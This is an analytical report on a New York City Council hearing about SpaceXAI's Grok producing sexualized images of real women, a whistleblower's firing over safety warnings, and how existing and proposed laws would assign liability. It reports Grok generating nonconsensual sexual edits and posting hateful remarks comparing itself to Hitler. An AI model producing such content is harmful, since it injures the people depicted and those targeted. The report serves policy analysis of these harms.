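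These summaries of the suit don't mention sexualized images. Neither does Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, which mentions safety, discriminatory bias and other risks. By June 2026 the images were Grok's best-known failure, so Kim's lawyers had every reason to cite them if he had warned about them. 凤凰网 reports that they cited hateful remarks Grok had posted, including one comparing itself to Hitler, as proof that his fears had come true. The full complaint may say more, but on the public evidence, Kim witnessed how xAI treated safety in general and had little to say about why its image filters failed that winter.

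xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters about the suit, and 凤凰网 likewise reported no comment from either. Castillo Madrid's answer that she was unaware of the firing is the closest thing to a public response from the hearing, and it left Kim's allegations undisputed but also untested. Kim has an interest in the outcome, both as a plaintiff and as president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had announced his appointment the week before he sued. Emails, staffing records and the presentation he says he was about to give would be better evidence than either side's word.

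### When Jess Asato testified

Jess Asato, the British member of Parliament who is suing xAI in London, told the Council about that dispute and the explicit images and videos that Grok had allegedly generated with her likeness, without her consent. She probably testified on October 5, since EFE lists her among that day's witnesses, together with outside experts and industry whistleblowers. BKReader is less explicit about the date, because it mentions her testimony in its report on the October 16 hearing but directly after a sentence about the earlier session.

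If she did testify then, the Council heard about Grok's images eleven days before SpaceXAI appeared, so the company could not reasonably have been surprised when Menin raised them. The images would also have been part of the Council's general inquiry before SpaceXAI became its only subject.

Asato described what happened when other people used her likeness against her will, which Menin could not show with a picture she chose to make of herself. Asato's account could not show how many New Yorkers had gone through the same thing, and the published reports do not name any city resident who testified about a picture someone else had made. One of the many speakers on October 5 may have done so without a reporter mentioning it.

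### Why the Council rejected the testimony

Menin and De La Rosa rejected the testimony in statements. The Council does not appear to have voted on it or issued formal findings. Menin said it had taken "a subpoena and the threat of continued legal action" to bring the company in, and that its testimony was still "simply unacceptable." According to EFE, she also called it unsatisfactory and not credible.

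These are two different complaints, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

The first, that Castillo Madrid did not answer the questions, is well supported. The company had been under subpoena since September 28, yet it sent someone who could not explain a failure of its best-known safeguards. The Council's release may leave out her better answers, but it is hard to see how more context would make her offer to look into the picture an explanation of it.

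The second is that what she did say was untrue. Menin argued, according to EFE, that Grok had quickly made a sexualized picture of her, that thousands of nonconsensual images of women and children were circulating online, and that neither fact fit a company focused on safety. But a company can work seriously on safety and still have filters that miss things. Every image filter with published test results, including OpenAI's, misses some forbidden pictures. The picture of Menin contradicts a claim that Grok's controls always work, but no account reports Castillo Madrid making that claim. If an ordinary request was enough to produce the picture, though, "strict" is a doubtful description.

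Menin's accusation of lying was about Kim. According to Kang, Menin told reporters after the hearing that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying even under oath. In New York, perjury requires a false statement that the witness does not believe to be true, so a witness who is badly prepared or mistaken has not committed it. A prosecutor would have to bring the charge, and none of the reports mentions the Council asking one to do so.

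There are good reasons to doubt that Castillo Madrid had never heard of the matter. Kim's lawsuit named SpaceX as a defendant, and Reuters covered it in the week of the largest stock market listing ever. Government affairs staff follow news of that kind and normally prepare for a hearing by finding out who else will testify. But Kim lost his job months before SpaceX bought xAI, and Castillo Madrid may have meant that she had no personal knowledge of the circumstances, which could be true of almost anyone outside Kim's team. The short accounts don't give the exact question or her exact words, which would matter a great deal.

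### The case for Castillo Madrid

The fairest criticism is probably of the company's choice of witness, but the subpoena ordered Musk or another representative to testify and, as far as is known, did not require an engineer. Other developers had also sent policy officials on October 5. A government affairs manager can describe her company's rules and positions, but she wouldn't normally know which filter had allowed a particular picture. An engineer might not have known either without the request and the company's records, and offering to find out was better than guessing under oath.

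Sources differ on which part of the business she worked for. BKReader and The Riverdale Press place her at SpaceXAI, while Kang and Norman-Diamond and Cirrone (2026), in *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety*, describe her as SpaceX's senior manager. If she worked for the parent company, she may have spent much of her time on rockets and satellites, which would make her limited knowledge of Grok less surprising.

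The lawsuits over Grok's images, and Kim's own suit, also gave her reason to be careful, but she could have said that she would not discuss pending litigation. According to BKReader, she instead said she was unaware, which exposed her to Menin's accusation.

The company has less of an excuse. In a federal lawsuit, a party that wants to question a company can list topics in advance, and the company must send someone prepared to answer for it on them. Council hearings have no equivalent rule, but SpaceXAI could have prepared its witness the same way. Menin was bound to ask about sexualized images, safety staff and Kim. A two-page briefing with recent failure rates, the number of people working on safeguards and an agreed statement about the lawsuit would have covered most of the questions the accounts describe. Either the company did not have that information ready, or it chose not to share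 it.

The Council could also have done more, such as sending questions ahead or asking for a second witness who worked on the image model. Instead, it relied on live questions about a picture that SpaceXAI may not have seen beforehand, which produced a memorable exchange but very little technical information.

### How much of the hearing was about images

The published accounts do not give the time spent on each subject, but they do show what different observers thought worth reporting.

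| Account | Images | Whistleblowers and staffing | Other risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BKReader | Menin's picture, Asato's dispute, a bill on AI depictions of elected officials | Kim's firing, the three safety staff, a bill on whistleblower rewards | None specified |
| The Riverdale Press | Menin's picture | Whistleblower protections | Privacy, guardrails, AI acting on its own |
| Calibre800 (EFE) | Menin's picture, "tasteful nudes," images circulating online | Kim's firing | Safety protocols in general |
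| Kang (citing PIX11) | None | Kim's firing, pressure to bypass safety features | Bombs and biological weapons |

All four accounts cover whistleblowers, and three cover images. Privacy and loss of control appear in only one, as items in De La Rosa's list. Kang's article doesn't mention images, probably because it is a short piece about a Korean engineer for a Korean American newspaper. Reporters also favor what is easy to picture, such as a politician confronting a company with a sexualized image of herself, over an exchange about data retention. The hearing may have been more evenly divided among these topics than the coverage was.

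The images gave the Council an example of a failure that anyone could understand, and Kim gave an insider's explanation of why a company might let such failures happen. His explanation covered far more than images, so the hearing remained about AI safety. CBS News also described it that way, in a summary that does not mention the images.

On October 5, Menin had asked the other companies to commit under oath to holding back any model that failed an internal or outside safety evaluation, EFE reported. The question applies to weapons, hacking and loss of control as much as to images. It was also relevant to SpaceXAI, which had released a new image model in August without publishing a failure rate for sexualized edits. It is unclear from the accounts whether anyone asked Castillo Madrid for the same commitment.

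### Letters and other follow-up

At the end of the hearing, De La Rosa said that the conversation would continue and that the Council would keep pursuing legislation. In a Riverdale Press story published on October 23, she said the committee had "letters prepared for follow-up." BKReader had also reported plans for further correspondence, bills and advocacy.

The reports do not say what the committee asked for in the letters, whether it had sent them or when the company would have to reply. They also mention no second subpoena, no new threat to go to court and no result from the safety team's promised look at Menin's picture. Although the Council thought its answers were poor, SpaceXAI had complied with the order to testify by showing up, so a judge would have had little left to enforce. The letters are only requests, so if the company ignores them, the committee would need a new subpoena,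 this time for documents, to obtain the failure rates and staffing figures that the company's witness did not provide.

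## What New York can require of an image generator

The Committee on Technology can ask SpaceXAI for better safeguards in a letter, but only a law can require them. New York's existing laws mostly punish people who share fake nude or sexually explicit pictures. None requires an AI company to prevent such pictures, and none seems to cover a picture that merely puts a real woman in a bikini. The main bill before the Council would cover a bikini picture only if the woman is an elected official or a candidate.

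### Intro 504

Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams introduced Intro 504 on January 29, 2026. The bill would let elected officials and candidates tell the owner of a generative AI system in writing that they do not authorize "manipulated audio, photos, or videos with their likeness" (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 504*, 2026). The owner would then have to stop users from generating such media. A violation would be a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $2,500 per depiction, and the official could also ask a court for an order. An owner would not be liable for media processed by a third party it does not control.

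As summarized, the bill would cover both sexual images and harmless ones, such as a picture of the mayor on a surfboard. The summary gives no deadline for acting on a notice and no defense for a company that tried hard to comply but failed. The Committee of the Whole, the format the Council used on October 5, has "laid over" the bill, meaning it postponed the bill without a vote.

The idea behind Williams's bill predates Grok's image generation, although the bill looks like a response to Grok because Williams introduced it two weeks after X announced its January restrictions. In July 2024, a month before Grok could make pictures, State Assembly member Clyde Vanel proposed a bill with nearly the same title, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2024).

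The January introduction date is also weak evidence that Grok prompted Intro 504. Intro 12 was introduced the same day, so the Council probably introduced hundreds of bills then, as it does at the start of a session. It isn't clear whether Williams drew on Vanel's bill or the Council had an earlier version of its own. Grok probably wasn't why anyone first wrote Intro 504, but it gave Council members a vivid reason to pass it.

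Vanel reintroduced his bill the following January. That version, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is more lenient than Intro 504. A company would have 60 days after a notice to adopt a "reasonable method" of preventing realistic depictions of the official. It would owe the official $100 per depiction, up to $100,000, if it failed to do so, but nothing for pictures that got past a method it had adopted. The bill covers only systems whose "primary function" is to generate pictures or sound, so SpaceXAI could argue that it doesn't cover Grok, which mainly answers in text. BillTrack50's *NY A00235* (2025) lists the bill as in committee since January 7, 2026.

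Neither bill protects ordinary New Yorkers. If a teacher or student sent SpaceXAI the same letter the Speaker sent, the company could ignore it.

### The whistleblower bill and Intro 12

Menin's other proposal would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties that authorities recover from AI companies that break the law. BKReader calls it Introduction 2605, but no other account confirms the number. The number could be a temporary one that the Council assigns to bills before their formal introduction.

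The reward depends on another law that authorizes a fine. Devin Kim told the Council that only three people at xAI worked on AI safety training, but understaffing a safety team does not appear to violate any city law, so there would be no fine to share. The two bills could still work together if SpaceXAI ignored a notice under Intro 504, because an employee would know that long before anyone outside the company could prove it.

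Menin also sponsors Intro 12, which covers AI-made material in local election campaigns. It began in 2024 as Intro 293, a ban on deceptive media close to an election. Paul Seamus Ryan, executive director of the city's Campaign Finance Board, warned that the ban might face First Amendment challenges like those in other states, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 293*. By June 2026 the proposal had become a disclosure rule, according to its title in Ryan (2026), *Testimony of Paul Seamus Ryan*. Campaigns and outside spenders would have to report their use of AI or face a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 12* (2026). The rule would apply to people who use an image generator in a campaign, but not to the company that makes it.

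### The laws already in force

| Law | Whom it binds | Which pictures | Who enforces it | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City law on intimate images (2017) | Someone who got or recorded the image of the victim | Exposed intimate parts or sexual activity | Prosecutors, or the victim in a civil suit | Up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, or damages |
| State Penal Law, section 245.15 | Anyone who shares the image intending harm | Exposed intimate parts or sexual conduct, including digital fakes | Prosecutors | Up to 364 days in jail |
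| State Civil Rights Law, section 52-c | People and companies that share the material | Digitally made nudity or sexual conduct | The person depicted | Damages, legal fees, a court order |
| Federal Take It Down Act, criminal part | Anyone who knowingly publishes the image | Nudity or sexually explicit conduct, including realistic fakes | Federal prosecutors | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor |
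| Federal Take It Down Act, removal part | Platforms for user content | The same | Federal Trade Commission | Civil penalties for failing to remove |

The city passed its law in 2017, before AI image editing was common, and aimed it at former partners who shared private photographs. The law applies to a "covered recipient," meaning someone who recorded the image or obtained it from the person shown. A stranger who used Grok to generate a fake nude image of someone is probably not a covered recipient, because the victim never had such an image to give.

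New York State made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in 2023, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview*. Prosecutors must prove that the person who shared the image intended to harm the victim emotionally, financially or physically, which is hard to do if the defendant thought it was a joke.

The state's civil law does not require that intent, only that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted had not consented. It also defines "person" to include companies, so it is the existing New York law that could most plausibly apply to SpaceXAI. However, as passed in 2020, section 52-c described the material as part of an "audio visual work," and a defendant could argue that this means video and not a still picture.

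The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This removal requirement clearly covers X. Grok's own website is a less certain case, because the requirement applies mainly to services that exist to carry users' content.

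All of these laws concern sharing an image. None of them makes a company responsible simply because its software can produce one.

### One picture under each law

The picture Menin actually made was lawful because she agreed to it. Suppose instead that a stranger tags @Grok under a photograph of her in a suit and asks it to show her in a bikini, and Grok posts the result in the thread. The next table shows who would be liable for that picture, for a nude version, and for similar pictures of a woman who is not a public figure.

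| Law | Menin in a bikini | Menin nude | A private woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intro 504, if passed | SpaceXAI, if Menin had given notice | SpaceXAI, if Menin had given notice | Nobody, for either picture |
| City law on intimate images | Nobody | Probably nobody | Same as for Menin |
| State crime | Nobody | The user, if he meant to harm her | Same as for Menin |
| State civil law | Nobody | The user, and possibly SpaceXAI | Same as for Menin |
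| Take It Down Act, criminal part | Nobody | The user, if the other conditions are met | Same, with less room to claim public concern |
| Take It Down Act, removal part | Nobody | X, if it ignored a valid request | Same as for Menin |

Nobody is liable for the bikini picture under any of the laws in force. If the Council passed Intro 504, Menin would gain a remedy, but a private woman would not. She might try another claim, such as defamation or harassment, but those laws weren't written for this purpose, and her claim would depend heavily on what else the user did.

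The nude version is a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove who published it, because the stranger typed the request and xAI's own account posted the picture. The prosecutor could argue that someone who asks for a picture in a public thread, knowing that Grok answers there, has intentionally published it. That argument seems sound, though a defendant would dispute it. Under the civil law, the woman could also sue SpaceXAI as the publisher. She would have to show that the company should have known she had not consented, and the company would probably raise Section 230 as a defense.

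If the stranger used the Grok app and kept the nude picture to himself, none of the existing laws would clearly apply. Minnesota's lawyers have argued in another case that Grok disseminates a picture as soon as it delivers the picture to the user who asked for it. A New York court could accept that reasoning under the civil law, but doing so would be a new reading of the statute.

The rules are stricter for images of children. Federal CSAM law covers altered pictures that appear to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct, and possession alone can be a crime. A swimsuit picture of a 15-year-old would often fall outside that law, unless the pose or focus made it a "lascivious exhibition."

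### Minnesota's law and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's law regulates the tool by barring websites, apps and other services from letting users generate an intimate part that the original photograph of an identifiable person does not show, if the result is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. Intimate parts include the inner thighs, buttocks and breasts as well as the genitals and groin. The company, not the user, pays the penalty, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). The penalty can reach $500,000, and victims can also sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). State legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1.

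This law would probably cover the bikini picture, whoever the woman was. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law applies when software makes a fully dressed person appear in a Speedo, but not when a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in one.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Fortune (2026) described the suit as a possible test of how far states can regulate AI under the Constitution.

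#### What each side argues

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of real people without their consent. Its objection is that the law bans too much protected speech along with them. The law covers pictures with no nudity, has no exception for political, artistic or medical images, and applies even when the person shown has agreed. A company can also break it without meaning to, despite having rules and filters against such pictures. One of the company's examples is a picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers, Gizmodo reported.

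Minnesota first answers that its law regulates what a tool can do, and that xAI isn't speaking when Grok carries out a user's request. The state also argues that xAI can't claim to defend its users' speech, because its own policy already bans nudifying real people. That second argument is rhetorically strong, but it may not decide the case. Courts sometimes let a company challenge a law on behalf of people whose speech the law would suppress, and xAI allows some of the pictures that Minnesota's law would cover.

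The state also argues that laws against sharing come too late, because the injury happens when Grok makes the picture. A victim has to find an image before asking a platform to remove it, and more than half of victims do not know who made it. xAI cites its own enforcement figures for 2026 as evidence of effort: 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and 244 arrests. The state cites the same figures to show how much abuse its existing laws had failed to stop.

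Minnesota's position is weakest on satire. Its lawyers wrote that the law fully exempts parody, because a reasonable person would not believe a parody was real. But they also wrote that xAI's example, a picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman, would be acceptable if someone made it without automatic tools, for instance in Photoshop. That comes close to admitting that the law covers a realistic AI version. Satire can look realistic and still make an obvious joke, and a judge may want a clearer exception for it.

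The state has a better answer on consent. An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, so the law removes only one way of making the picture. That answer might be less satisfying to someone who wants Grok to show her in a swimsuit she is thinking of buying.

#### What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on the First Amendment question. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 to suspend Minnesota's law before it took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask (Frank (2026), *Order*). He refused again on September 4, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair, and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State," according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A few days later he declined to suspend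 the law during the appeal (Miller (2026), *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

The federal appeals court in St. Louis disagreed with him and on October 2 put the law on hold while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons.

Courts normally consider who is likely to win before they grant such an order, so the order is a somewhat bad sign for Minnesota, but it is hard to infer more than that. In February the same court had left another Minnesota law, a ban on election deepfakes, in force because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI had waited less than three months, so the difference in delay could explain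 the different results, whatever the court's view on free speech.

The St. Louis court's decisions don't bind judges in New York, which is under a different federal appeals court. In 2001, the New York appeals court upheld an order against publishing code that unlocked DVDs. The judges treated the code as partly speech but held that the government could regulate what the code did. That decision helps the tool argument, and Minnesota cited it. But an image generator differs from a DVD decoder because its output is a picture, so a judge could still find that the law targets expression.

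### How Intro 504 would fare

Intro 504 is more vulnerable than Minnesota's law. It protects people whom the public has the strongest right to mock and criticize, and it would cover pictures that are neither sexual nor deceptive. Williams has said that AI can make officials appear to say or do things they never did. But the bill's summary does not require a picture to deceive anyone, so an official could use the bill to stop a plainly labeled cartoon.

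In April 2025 Musk's company X sued over Minnesota's ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections, arguing that the law violated free speech, was too vague and conflicted with Section 230 (The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025)). Intro 504 is broader because it isn't limited to elections. Reason Foundation's *New York’s proposed political deepfake ban suppresses speech* makes a First Amendment case against a state bill on depictions of officials, and most of that case would also apply to the city's bill.

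Limiting Intro 504 to realistic sexual images made without consent would answer much of this criticism, but not all of it. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell in *Hustler* magazine because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. A realistic nude fake of the Speaker is very different from that parody, but an absurd picture of her in a bikini on the steps of City Hall might not be. If the bill were limited this way, there would also be little reason for it to protect only officials.

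### State law, federal law and the city's borders

New York lets its cities pass local laws that are consistent with state law. A court can strike down a local law that contradicts a state law, or one on a subject that the Legislature meant to regulate alone. Nothing in the state's laws on intimate images clearly prevents the city from acting, but Vanel's bill could create a conflict. If the Legislature decided that a company should pay $100 per picture, and nothing if it had made reasonable efforts, the city would struggle to defend a $2,500 fine without that exception. Camarda (2026) raised concerns about similar overlaps in *Reinvent Albany Testimony on NYC Council Bills Regulating AI and Prediction Markets*, supporting the intent of Intro 12 but wanting the Council to account better for existing law.

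Section 230 is the most likely federal obstacle, though how well it protects an image generator is unsettled. The Take It Down Act does not appear to prevent states and cities from adding stricter rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but only Congress or the courts can override a valid state or city law.

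SpaceXAI's location outside New York is less of a problem. A state or city can generally regulate a product that a company offers to people there, even if the company has to change the product. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on pork from farms in other states.

The Minnesota case is also evidence that local compliance is possible. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), the company disabled nudification for users in the state after the law took effect and moderated their image-editing prompts over 10% more. This casts doubt on the company's claim to the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualizing real people. If there was still something to disable in Minnesota, users in New York presumably still had access to it. The company may only have tightened its treatment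 of borderline pictures, such as shirtless men, but it has not published enough to show whether this is the case.

Location-based restrictions are harder to apply to a city than to a state. Software that estimates location from an internet address can place a Manhattan user in Jersey City, and hundreds of thousands of people cross the city's borders every day. SpaceXAI might find it easier to apply a city rule to all of New York State. A local rule would still not stop a user in Ohio from altering a photograph of someone in Queens.

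### What a workable duty would say

A law that punishes every forbidden picture sets a standard that no known filter can meet. In OpenAI's test of its own image generator, 27 of 685 forbidden pictures, or about 4%, got past both filters in standard mode. Suppose SpaceXAI did better and missed only 1% of 10,000 forbidden requests, so that 100 pictures got through. The most it could owe would vary enormously:

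| Law or bill | Calculation | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanel's state bill | 100 × $100, or nothing if its method was reasonable | $10,000 |
| Intro 504 | 100 × $2,500 | $250,000 |
| Minnesota's law | 100 × $500,000, if each picture is a separate violation | $50 million |

Large penalties give a company a good reason to improve its filters, but they also encourage it to block anything doubtful. A duty to take reasonable measures is fairer, if someone checks what "reasonable" means. Vanel's bill defines it partly by industry standards and cost-effectiveness. This definition would reward a company for being no worse than its competitors, even if they all had poor safeguards.

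The law also has to tell the company whom to protect. Intro 504 relies on a list of people, which works for a small group. As with the order Jess Asato wants in London, a filter could check uploaded faces against those of officials who had sent a notice. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and the errors are independent, the chance that an ordinary face wrongly matches someone on a list of N people is:

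P(false match) = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

With 500 officials on the list, the chance that a photograph matches somebody is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the list contained 8 million New Yorkers, the chance would be 99.97%, so nearly every photograph would match somebody. The city therefore cannot protect everyone by extending Intro 504's method.

Minnesota's definition is easier to apply to everyone because it depends on whether the new picture shows an intimate part that the original did not. Software can compare the two pictures without knowing who the person is or whether she agreed. It will make mistakes, particularly when a user reaches the result through a series of small edits or starts from text alone, and it will block some adults who are editing their own photographs.

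A New York law that borrowed that test could add what Minnesota's lacks and what the Council failed to get in October:

- **A defined harm.** The duty would cover realistic sexual or intimate edits of identifiable people, including edits that put them in underwear or swimwear, with an exception for obvious satire.
- **A measured standard.** An outside tester would send the system a fixed set of requests, including repeated attempts and multistep edits, and the law would set a maximum failure rate.
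- **A count of false alarms.** The company would report how many lawful edits its filters blocked, so that it could not pass the test by refusing everything.
- **A deadline for repairs.** Penalties would start when the company failed the test and did not fix the problem in time, or when it ignored a known failure.

The first item carries the most legal risk, because xAI's free speech argument is strongest on swimwear. The Council could pass the testing and reporting parts without it. Courts have been more willing to accept some disclosure rules. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 xAI failed to get that law blocked while its lawsuit continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

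Courts can also block reporting rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of another California law, which made social networks describe how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges objected that the state was making companies express opinions on controversial subjects. SpaceXAI would have a harder time calling a failure rate on a fixed set of test images an opinion, because it is closer to a crash-test score.
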